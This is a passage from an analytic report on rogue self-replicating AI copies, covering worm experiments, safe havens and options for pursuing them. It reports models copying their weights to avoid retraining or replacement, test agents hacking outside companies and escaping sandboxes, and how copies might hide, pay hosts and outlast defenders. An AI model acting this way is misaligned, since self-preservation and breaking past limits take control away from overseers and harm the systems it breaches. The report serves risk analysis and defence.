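Single attempts failed more often than one would expect from these totals. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, multiplied the success rates of the three steps (roughly 80%, 53% and 88%) and got about 37% for a full attack, which he found high enough to be concerning. The worm did better over a week because its copies kept retrying machines that earlier copies had failed to enter.

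The worm also broke into machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The researchers had given it access to published information about these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Companies often take months to fix a known flaw, so a worm that can exploit a new one within days would find many of them still exposed.

Moving the model itself was a smaller part of the experiment. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, and in the main runs every copy used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up a working model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Copies on smaller machines sent their questions to a model on another machine.

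Guan and colleagues stress that this design has no single point of control, but a pursuer could still exploit its dependence on machines with GPUs. These serve much the same function as a botnet's command servers, and there are far fewer of them than infected machines. Shutting down most of them might leave many copies unable to plan an attack, though the remaining GPU machines could take over some of the work.

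People built this worm, designed its harness and wrote the tools it used to install itself. The worm shows what a criminal could do with a freely available model. It is weaker evidence of what a model could do alone, because the researchers found that the model often made errors when it had to set up its own software without those tools.

### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

All of the self-copying models so far needed expensive GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, ran three kinds of experiment to investigate whether small models could copy themselves using household devices instead. They published their results on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

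In the first experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. In the second, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Each box cost about $55, and none had enough memory to hold the model alone. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second, so a thousand tokens took about 43 minutes.

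The third experiment was the closest to self-copying. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and told an AI worm on one of them to find the others and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% afterwards.

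GLM-5.2 did not copy itself in these trials. The imitation devices were too small to run it, so it directed the operation from a separate server (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound because the devices accepted connections without a login. They wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

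Saxton's own trial illustrates how limited the smallest models still are. He ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

Zhou and Freeman expect a self-copying program on such devices to spread slowly, doubling in days. This is an estimate, because nothing spread beyond the test network. They also predict that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2 on a simplified test by the end of 2026. They say only that small self-copying models may become possible soon after that. The deadline is still some weeks away, so the forecast could still come true.

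### Reactions to the Anthropic study

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, dismissed the study, objecting that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines had no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and it had still failed to demonstrate what the headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study more seriously, as a reminder to watch for when models gain a dangerous ability. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems.

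Kurtzer is right that no model in the study copied itself from device to device. His point about instructions matters less if the worry is that a criminal would give a model the same instructions. The missing password is also more realistic than it may look. The Popa botnet behind NetNut included many cheap TV boxes, so someone else can take control of such devices in large numbers.

Running a model on these boxes would be harder than relaying traffic through them. The 15 boxes in the experiment were on one network. Boxes in 15 different homes would have to exchange data over ordinary Internet connections, which would probably make a very slow model even slower. If an owner unplugged one box, the remaining boxes would have to replace its piece of the model before they could continue.

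The largest models could not run on such devices at all. Nolan writes that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. That is about 40 times as many as Qwen3.5-122B, which needed two high-end GPUs in Palisade's tests. If each parameter took up a similar amount of memory, a 5-trillion-parameter model would fill at least 60 of those GPUs. That many linked GPUs are hard to find outside a data centre, and their owner would probably notice somebody else using them.

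### Models that reached outside systems during tests

Developers test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model from reaching real systems. In 2026 several models acted outside their sandboxes. That year, Anthropic said that a preview version of Claude Mythos had escaped its sandbox, gained Internet access and sent a message. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* treats the announcement as hype. Air and colleagues accept that the escape happened but note that the model did not transfer or copy its weights.

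A more serious case became public in July. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking puzzles, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. About 95% of those agents ran on an unreleased internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which draws on reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR. The British government opened an inquiry. This was the first known case of an AI model leaving a test on its own and hacking an outside company, according to Koopman's *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). Common Dreams reports that two outside companies were victims.

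On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents had reached the Internet through a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Anthropic's models already had Internet access because of a misunderstanding with a partner company, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. They had been told that the test environment was simulated and had no Internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In both companies' tests, the models ran without some of the safeguards in the public versions.

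Many reports called these events escapes. *AI escaped its sandbox*, a guide for readers who don't program, aims to clarify that word. The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out and full escape. A model breaks in when it enters a system it has no permission to use, and it breaks out when it gets past the barriers around its test. In a full escape, the model would be running on machines its developer doesn't control.

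OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and then broke into other systems. Anthropic's three models already had Internet access, so they broke into other systems without having to escape first. Claude Mythos escaped its test environment. None of these accounts describes a full escape, in which a model copies its weights to another machine and starts running there. While the weights remain on the developer's machines, the developer can stop the model by ending the test, without needing the cooperation of a foreign host or government.

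Commentators disagree about how much the Hugging Face case should worry people. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning shot so far that AI may become catastrophically dangerous. The Cybernetic Forests essay rejects the idea that the models went rogue. They were working on puzzles that required hacking, so it is unsurprising that they hacked. But a barrier meant to contain them failed, and it would have failed just as badly if they had been trying to copy themselves.

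### Whether models copy themselves without instructions

In Palisade's and Anthropic's experiments, people told the models to spread. There is less evidence that models would do so without being told. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them.

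Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given a chance to copy its weights out, the model did so in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a comparison group. The researchers had staged both the motive and the opportunity. In its own evaluations, the AI Security Institute has seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself, even as the models it tests have become much better at the task.

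Air and colleagues expect this to change as developers train models to pursue longer tasks, because a model cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off. Their argument is based on training incentives, and the evaluations have not yet confirmed it. Meanwhile, two leading developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

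### Survival against defenders

The longest of these experiments ran for seven days on an undefended network. Guan and colleagues installed no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine had at least one security flaw. They also chose not to give the worm a way to hide, because hiding would have made it more useful to criminals. A real worm might therefore be harder to notice, but it would also meet patched machines and people trying to remove it. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

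Self-copying leaves traces, because moving Qwen3.5-122B means transferring about 119 gigabytes and a running copy keeps a GPU busy. Air and colleagues warn that these traces may not stand out at companies working with AI, which do both every day. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes that a model needs to make a copy with the ten days that a typical company takes to detect an intruder. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because GPU time is expensive and an owner whose own work slows down has a reason to investigate. But removing one copy does not affect the others, as police found with botnets.

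The biggest gap in this evidence, for anyone interested in safe havens, is whether a copy could rent its own servers. In the 2026 experiments, the models entered machines that belonged to someone else or that researchers had left open. Palisade's chain ran on rented servers, but people had rented them. No model had to earn money, open an account with a hosting company, prove its identity, pay a monthly bill or replace a server after an abuse report. A bulletproof host's customers do these things routinely, and a copy that could do them would have less need to break into anything. RepliBench included tasks on obtaining resources but tested them separately from its other tasks, so it doesn't show whether a copy could keep paying for its servers for months while someone was trying to shut it down.

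## Whether safe havens would shelter rogue AI copies, in threat models

No experiments have tested whether an AI model could keep renting its own servers, so writers on AI risk have reasoned about it mostly through threat models, which set out step by step how a harm could come about. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contains an early version of the safe-haven idea, warning that rogue AIs could move their weights to poorly monitored data centres and so become hard to eradicate. The warning leaves open how the AIs would pay for the space and why nobody would remove them.

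### METR's argument

The evaluation group METR gave the first full answer in November 2024, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The threat model starts with AI agents that are already running outside anyone's control and need money, which they could earn through crime. METR calculated that 5% of the proceeds of business email fraud, in which a scammer poses as a supplier or manager to divert a payment, would be hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

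The agents would spend the money on GPUs. An AI is not a legal person, so a seller that checks its customers' identities should turn it away. METR thought that shell companies could get past basic checks, and that the agents could also buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. They would then spread themselves over many small, hidden clusters of computers, so that finding one would not expose the rest. METR concluded that if the agents hid competently, it would be impractical for the authorities to shut all of them down. METR's researchers disagreed about how large such a population would grow. The size matters because a few hundred hidden copies might be a problem for the police, while millions could rival a large company's workforce.

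This argument assumes that the clusters stay hidden, which they could do in Ohio as easily as in St Petersburg. A safe haven would make hiding less important, because the copies could survive there even after investigators found them.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) made a shorter case six months earlier on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Segerie argued that if a GPU costs a dollar an hour, the main question is whether an AI can steadily earn that much. Such an AI could become like an endemic virus, since it needs to persist in only one place to spread again. Segerie wanted a treaty against the spread of such models before AIs reached that point. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, claiming that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. This is too strong as a general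 rule, because shutting down a server still removes the copy on it, and whether that is enough depends on how fast new copies replace the lost ones.

### The debate on LessWrong

A critic replying to Segerie called the threat overrated for models of roughly human ability. The critic argued that rogue copies would operate on the fringes of society while people constantly tried to detect them, and would need to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power, to stay relevant. If they began to spend large sums, the police would notice. Companies would also be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some in sensitive jobs where a misaligned model could do more damage. The critic added that researchers first proposed autonomous replication as a measure because it is easier to test for than danger itself, and that others had since mistakenly treated replication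 as the threat.

Segerie's defenders answered that copies good at hacking could steal the companies' progress instead of matching it. They also thought rogue copies would matter most if governments tried to slow AI development, because the copies would ignore the slowdown.

In another exchange, about hosting, one participant thought it would be hard to stop an AI from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. Others disagreed, and one reported renting three machines with eight high-end GPUs each the week before, without any identity check. Even if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, some other country might keep laxer ones to attract AI businesses. That country could become a haven for rogue copies simply because it wanted the rental income.

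Sales of computing power look easier to police than fraud, since there are far fewer GPU sellers than potential fraud victims. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) recommends strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms to keep rogue AI from accumulating resources. But such checks have to cover nearly every seller, and the bulletproof host MaxiDed had hundreds of suppliers. The participant who argued most fully for the threat conceded that the world could shut rogue copies out of most of the GPU supply, and claimed only that eliminating every copy would be hard. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a small surviving population would matter.

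Competition might keep the number of rogue copies small even without enforcement. If a freely available model can earn more than its GPU costs, companies will run it for profit, raising the price of GPUs and lowering the price of the model's work. A rogue copy doing legal work would then barely break even. Crime might pay better, but human criminals can compete using the same models, and a copy that steals also attracts attention. A copy that does little harm may survive because nobody thinks it is worth hunting down.

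### What later evidence changes

Since METR wrote, Palisade has reported that open-weight models broke into prepared machines and copied themselves there. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, still describes copying onto outside infrastructure as out of reach, but it relies on tests from 2025, and Palisade's results came out a month before it.

Running a copy has also become cheap. Air and colleagues give cloud prices of $1 to $2 an hour for the one GPU needed to run Qwen3.6-27B and $5 to $8 an hour for the two needed to run Qwen3.5-122B, so Segerie's guess of a dollar an hour was reasonable for the smaller model. That model also fits on the best consumer GPUs. A leading company's model would still have to steal its own weights and find much more hardware, but Air and colleagues suggest that it could avoid this by training a smaller model to imitate it or by using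 another model instead.

There is much less evidence about income. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, describes agents trying to support themselves through prediction markets, odd jobs and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but the essay warns that results are hard to separate from hype. If copies cannot reliably earn enough to pay for computing power, METR's argument fails at its first step, except for copies that steal it.

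The essay is mainly about a kind of agent that METR's argument does not depend on. Agents built with the free program OpenClaw consist of a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, and send prompts to a model that usually runs on an AI company's servers. Such an agent can copy itself to a new server in seconds. The company still controls the model and can refuse the agent's requests, so the agent is not a rogue AI copy in the strict sense. But it can switch to another company, or to an open-weight model on somebody else's machine, and it needs no more from its own host than a spammer does.

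### How an AI copy differs from a criminal server

The biggest difference is hardware. At Air and colleagues' prices, a month on one GPU costs about $730 to $1,460, and a month on the pair about $3,650 to $5,840. That is 5 to 40 times what MaxiDed typically charged for a physical server on which it allowed abuse, though its prices are from before 2019. GPU servers are also scarcer than ordinary ones, so a copy would find it harder than a spammer to replace a supplier that threw it out. An OpenClaw agent avoids the expense but depends on whoever runs its model.

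Unlike phishing pages, AI copies don't need a public address. Blocklists and domain seizures make a phishing page useless by stopping victims from reaching it. A copy can work entirely through connections it opens itself, as an infected home computer does, so it needs no domain name and can change its address freely. It would still produce traffic, and Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue AI by its IP address, although a relay service like NetNut would make this harder. Disconnecting the host's whole network, as happened to McColo, would hurt a copy more than a blocklist would. The copy could keep running, but it could not earn money or contact other copies.

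A rogue copy that has money should have little difficulty paying a host. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that the ability to acquire cryptocurrency is virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources, and notes that some self-replication tests check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Many bulletproof hosts accept cryptocurrency and ask few questions. However, investigators can trace these payments, as TRM Labs did with Virtualine's customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a hypothetical unleashed AI that steals cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and keeps copies of itself in scattered data centres. If a copy paid its host with stolen cryptocurrency, investigators might already be tracing the money when it made its first payment.

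A rogue copy has no operator for the police to arrest, but they can arrest people who help it. To get its own hardware, a copy would need people to take delivery of the GPUs, plug them in and perhaps act as director of a shell company. These helpers might not know who they were working for, but they could lead investigators to the machines.

Having no operator can also be a weakness for a rogue copy. A Russian hacker can call on friends in the security services, and Russia's constitution protects him, as a citizen, from extradition. A copy might manage to pay bribes, but it has no citizenship, and a government that wants to get rid of it only has to switch off the machine it runs on.

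A rogue AI copy would take longer to move than a phishing page, though not by much. At one gigabit per second, the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B would transfer in about 16 minutes, and a 5-trillion-parameter model stored in the same way would take about 11 hours. Finding a free machine with enough GPUs would probably take longer. A copy of an open-weight model may not have to move its weights. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that the weights were on Hugging Face, a public site, and downloaded them.

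### Whether a haven state would want the copy

Russian ransomware gangs avoid Russian targets, and their leaders have a reason to keep doing so because they live where Russian police can arrest them. A rogue AI copy gives its host state no such assurance. It could attack a local hospital or ministry as easily as a foreign one, and nobody could be held responsible for its behaviour or promise that it would stop. A state that understood this would have a stronger reason to remove a rogue copy than to arrest a ransomware gang. That reason would be weaker if the copy had so far robbed only foreigners, because officials might expect it to keep sparing their own country.

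A state might also want to keep the copy. The weights of a leading American model would be valuable to a government whose own companies were behind, and officials could study them or put the model to work. If they succeeded in controlling it, the copy would be a stolen model rather than a rogue one, which is a serious but more familiar problem. It would be worse if the government wrongly believed it had the copy under control. A government would have less reason to keep a copy of an open-weight model, because it could download the weights itself.

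Distrust could also keep governments from cooperating on a takedown. If Washington told Moscow that a server in St Petersburg was running a dangerous AI, Russian officials might suspect a trick to disable a useful computer, or to find out how quickly they could locate one. They have some grounds for suspicion, since the FBI has broken into machines in Chelyabinsk. American officials could make the warning more credible by sharing technical evidence, but that might reveal how they had found the copy. They might also hesitate to tell a rival where it could obtain the weights of an American company's best model.

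Officials who distrust a takedown request might still switch off a rented server as a precaution and examine the disk afterwards, since doing so takes almost no money or effort. They are more likely to refuse if they think the machine is worth something to them.

A state is probably most likely to shelter a powerful private model that has harmed only foreigners, and least likely to shelter a freely available one that is spreading through the country's own networks. No government is known to have faced the choice, so this is an inference from how governments treat human criminals. It also assumes the government knows about the copy. A copy that attracts little attention might survive in a country because nobody there had looked for it.

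### A bulletproof host, a private cluster and hijacked devices

In Barnett and colleagues' optimistic case, a rogue AI has reached only a few data centres, which the authorities can find and shut down relatively easily. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on consumer hardware or a botnet, though the researchers doubt whether this would be technically feasible. Havens complicate the optimistic case, because the authorities may be unable to shut down a data centre they have found if the local government protects it.

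| Shelter | What could run there | What the copy would need | Where outsiders could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproof host | OpenClaw agents; small models if the host has GPUs | Monthly rent | The hardware's real owner, the upstream provider, payments |
| Private cluster in a haven | Large models | Hardware, premises and local helpers | Foreign connections and suppliers |
| Hijacked devices in many countries | Small models; agents that use GPUs elsewhere | Security flaws or open devices | Each device, and any GPU machine that many copies share |

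A bulletproof host would suit an OpenClaw agent better than a large model. Legitimate companies own much of the hardware these hosts use, and they would cut off some copies, as they did with MaxiDed's customers. The agent could survive those losses if it kept spare copies. It might not need a bulletproof host, though, because the service is only worth paying for if somebody complains. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that an agent that does nothing visibly harmful would look like any other web application. A legitimate host would then leave it alone, probably on better machines. The essay also mentions Moltbunker, a project that advertises hosting for AI agents without a central gatekeeper. It calls the project a suspected cryptocurrency scam but says a working version could appear within about a year.

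A private cluster in a haven offers the most protection for a large model, as long as the government refuses to act or fails to notice. A pair of high-end GPUs uses about as much electricity as a room heater, so a small cluster could sit in an office without standing out. The 60 or more GPUs that the largest models might need would use about 40 kilowatts, plus cooling, and would be harder to explain. The cluster also cannot move, so if the government changed its mind, as Myanmar's army did about the families that ran Kokang, the copy would lose everything it had not duplicated elsewhere.

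Copies running on hijacked devices don't need a haven, because they rely on their numbers to survive. Most of the devices would be in countries whose police were willing to help, but somebody would have to find and clean each one unless the copies shared a weak point. Guan and colleagues stress that a worm running on stolen computing power costs its creator nothing for each additional machine. However, most hijacked devices are poorly suited to running a capable model, as the slow TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment showed. Hijacked servers with GPUs would be far better, but there are fewer of them and their owners have more reason to notice the intrusion.

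A population of copies could combine these options. The most durable arrangement might be a few copies on good hardware in a haven and many short-lived ones elsewhere. If defenders removed the short-lived copies, those in the haven could launch new ones.

### A simple model of copies that return from a haven

The effect of such a reserve can be worked out with a small model. **The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real rate.** Let N be the number of copies running in countries that cooperate with takedowns. Each of them makes b new copies a day on average, and defenders remove a share r of them each day. Another H copies sit in a haven where nobody removes them, and each of those plants m new copies a day in the cooperating countries. The number N then changes at the rate

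dN/dt = (b − r)N + mH

If r is greater than b, defenders remove copies faster than the copies reproduce, but the haven keeps adding new ones. The population settles where the net loss, (r − b)N, equals the supply from the haven, mH:

N = mH / (r − b)

Suppose the haven holds 100 copies, each plants a new copy every ten days (m = 0.1), and copies elsewhere reproduce at the same rate (b = 0.1).

| Share removed per day (r) | Average life of a copy | With 100 copies in a haven | Without a haven |
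|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | Settles at 25 | Dies out |
| 0.2 | 5 days | Settles at 100 | Dies out |
| 0.1 | 10 days | Gains 10 a day without limit | Stays level |
| 0.05 | 20 days | Grows exponentially | Grows exponentially |

A haven matters most when defenders remove copies only slightly faster than the copies reproduce. With r at 0.11, the same 100 protected copies would sustain 1,000 others. If removal is slower than reproduction, the copies multiply with or without a haven, and if it is much faster, the haven prevents defenders from removing every copy, but few survive.

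Defenders can therefore gain a lot by working faster at home, even if the haven never cooperates. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the population by three quarters, as much as persuading the haven to remove 75 of its 100 copies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects dealing with an AI entrenched around the world to require either international coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. Under the model, defenders could instead keep the number low at home and tolerate the copies that remain. That would be reasonable if the copies were about as harmful as spammers, but reckless if a single copy could cause a catastrophe, which is the kind of case Gruetzemacher has in mind.

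Defenders may struggle to remove copies quickly. A typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. If half of all copies survived that long and defenders removed them at a steady rate, the removal rate r would be about 0.07 per day. With a replication rate b of 0.1 per day, the number of copies would grow.

Delay is harmful for the same reason. At b = 0.1, the population doubles about every seven days. Suppose a country is willing to help but requires a formal legal request, which takes 90 days, and removes nothing in the meantime. One copy would become e⁹, or roughly 8,100, if nothing else limited growth, though something almost certainly would. A hundred copies would become 810,000, and each would need a GPU or access to one.

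The model's most important omission is the limited supply of machines. Real growth would slow as the easy targets ran out, and if few machines were suitable, it might stop at a few dozen copies before defenders did anything. Money would similarly limit the number of copies on rented machines.

The model also treats the rates as fixed. Defenders who find a flaw common to all the copies could remove most of them in a day, as the French police did with Retadup. But copies that happen to hide better would survive longer and leave more descendants, so r might fall over time. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts this kind of evolution in OpenClaw agents, whose defining files can change a little with each copy. Outsiders could also reduce m without entering the haven, by filtering its traffic or fixing the flaws that its copies exploit.

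Finally, the threat model places all the reserve copies in the haven, but Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices, ready to restart once the emergency measures end. If the AI is open-weight, anyone can also download it and release it again, by mistake or on purpose. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a project that already aims to create self-replicating agents and release them. New copies could then keep appearing in cooperating countries even if every haven agreed to help with takedowns.

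## Whether pursuit must be autonomous, in proposals, exercises and precedents

The argument for autonomous pursuit is that rogue AI copies could multiply faster than people can approve each removal, and that some might run in countries where nobody will help. On this view, only software that finds and disables copies by itself, in any country, could keep up. The argument depends on separate premises about speed, reach and judgement.

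### Speed, reach and judgement

How quickly officers must approve removals depends on how fast copies appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer needs 15 minutes to check and approve one removal, and so can handle 32 in an eight-hour day. If 1,000 copies each make a new copy every ten days, 100 appear each day, and four officers can keep up. If every copy makes another every hour, which is roughly how long Palisade's models took, one copy becomes almost 17 million (2²⁴) in a day. Suitable machines would run out long before that, but even a few doublings in an afternoon could overwhelm a small office.

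However, officers do not have to approve each removal separately. In the Retadup case, one prosecutor's approval covered every machine that the gendarmes' server cleaned. The server could send only one reply, and only to machines that contacted it. Speed therefore calls for automation, but not necessarily for a program that makes its own plans.

The premise about reach is weaker than it looks. Defenders need to remove copies in a haven only if those copies do serious harm from there or send out new copies faster than defenders elsewhere can contain them. Autonomy saves time when there are many machines to enter, but an autonomous program still needs a password or a usable flaw to get into a server in St Petersburg, just as an FBI agent would.

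Judgement matters most when the machines differ from one another. Guan and colleagues' worm used a model to work out a new attack for each machine, and a program pursuing such a worm might need to do the same. It would also have to decide which copies are rogue. Retadup was unwanted on every computer it infected, but many people run Qwen models lawfully, and a rogue copy has the same weights as a lawful one. A simple program that searched for the weights would delete lawful copies too. To tell them apart, a pursuer would have to find out who rents the server and what the model has been doing there. Human review would be most valuable for these decisions, but it would also be slowest for them.

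### Four last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice. The paper assumes an extreme emergency in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. It leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, so its conclusions do not apply to a single copy on a rented server.

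Two of the options are self-spreading software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and run useless calculations, leaving less processor time for the rogue AI. They would have to break into systems and change themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to delete them. Vermeer would ideally give them an off switch but treats it as optional, partly because the AI might find and use it. Without one, the vermin could keep slowing the world's computers after the emergency ended.

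A "hunter/killer AI" would be a fully autonomous pursuer, following the rogue AI from machine to machine and deleting it. It would have to break in, defeat an adaptable opponent and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that no program could do the last two together, because the restrictions that kept it under control might also make it lose. Its main advantage would be computing power, since it could have whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to find processors on other people's machines. That should help somewhat even against a very capable AI, which would still be subject to the limits of computation and physics, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*.

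Vermeer rates these software tools as more likely to work than the other options but highly speculative. The analysis of hunter/killer AI concentrates on whether the program would work and stay under control. Vermeer discusses how nuclear powers might react to an electromagnetic pulse, but says little about how governments would respond if American software broke into their computers.

Another option is to shut down the Internet, which would stop copies from spreading and coordinating but would not remove any of them. Vermeer examines three ways of doing this:

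- **Routing.** The largest carriers could all stop announcing routes. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at the same moment.
- **Domain names.** Nine of the 12 organisations that operate the system's root servers are American, so this is the easiest part to reach. But other servers keep copies of the root data, and most lookups would work for about another day. An AI could also use IP addresses and ignore domain names.
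- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 submarine cables, some of them only planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes.

Shutting down the Internet would disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies. People would also have to organise the AI's removal offline, and a pursuer that spreads online could no longer spread.

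The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would expose about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land, which totals about 150 million square kilometres, would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Even a strong pulse might not be enough, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold. The plan would work only if the pulse still destroyed the right equipment, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the damage hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, and other nuclear powers did not mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that these conditions could all hold.

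None of the options looks reliable, and Vermeer concludes that governments should plan with their partners before a crisis, so that each can act quickly on its own territory.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how American officials might react to such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Vermeer is a co-author, so the two RAND studies are not independent.

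The two-hour exercise had two parts. At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

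The players' response depended on who they thought was attacking. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. A terrorist attack would have called for a broad coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, the players wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could have prevented it from responding correctly in the second week.

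Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs the players also wanted to counterattack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for faster analysis of AI models, rules of engagement for this new kind of opponent, and a back channel to China set up before a crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, according to the summary Smith and colleagues published in October 2025.

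Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former government officials. The exercise shows what such people would ask for, but it did not test whether their measures would work. Everyone played an American official, so the exercise also cannot show how a foreign government would react.

The exercise does give a reason to worry about pursuers, though. If the United States released one, officials in other countries would find unknown software breaking into their systems and face the question that divided the American players. The players considered the attack an act of war if China was behind it, and a government that traced the intrusion to the United States might conclude the same.

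### Welchia, Hajime and BrickerBot

Self-spreading programs have been used to remove other programs before, with mostly discouraging results. In August 2003, the Blaster worm began infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. About a week later, a second worm, Welchia, began entering through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch and restart the computer, according to InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*.

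Welchia did most of its damage through the traffic it sent out as it spread. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that it slowed Web services almost to a standstill on 50,000 US Navy computers. The Navy's antivirus software had already kept Blaster out, and the Navy had been about to install the patch after weeks of safety testing. A naval officer called the result an "unintentional denial-of-service attack" in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003).

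The worm also got into Air Canada's network, according to OODA Loop, and hit the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In September it reached the State Department. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* (Naraine, 2003) reports that it disrupted the system embassies used to check visa applicants against law-enforcement records, including the names of 78,000 suspected terrorists. The outage lasted a few hours and did no permanent damage. But if a foreign government had released Welchia to help clean up Blaster, that government would have accidentally disabled an American border-security system.

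The security researcher Nicholas Weaver thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, repeated a report that three quarters of the Navy network had become unusable. That may be too high, since 50,000 computers would be about half of a network that then had some 97,000 users. Most of the harm came from careless design, and a worm that searched for new machines more slowly would have caused less congestion. Others kept proposing such worms, under names including "predators" and "nematodes", and Weaver and Ellis (2006) argued against them again in *White Worms Don't Work*.

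Two later programs targeted insecure cameras, routers and similar devices, which criminals were then adding to a botnet called Mirai. Researchers discovered the first, Hajime, in October 2016. It got into devices by trying common passwords, then closed the ports that Mirai used. It displayed a message in which its author claimed to be securing systems, and researchers did not see it attack anyone. But restarting a device removed Hajime and left the device as exposed as before. Hajime's author could also send it new code, so hundreds of thousands of device owners had to rely on the author's good intentions.

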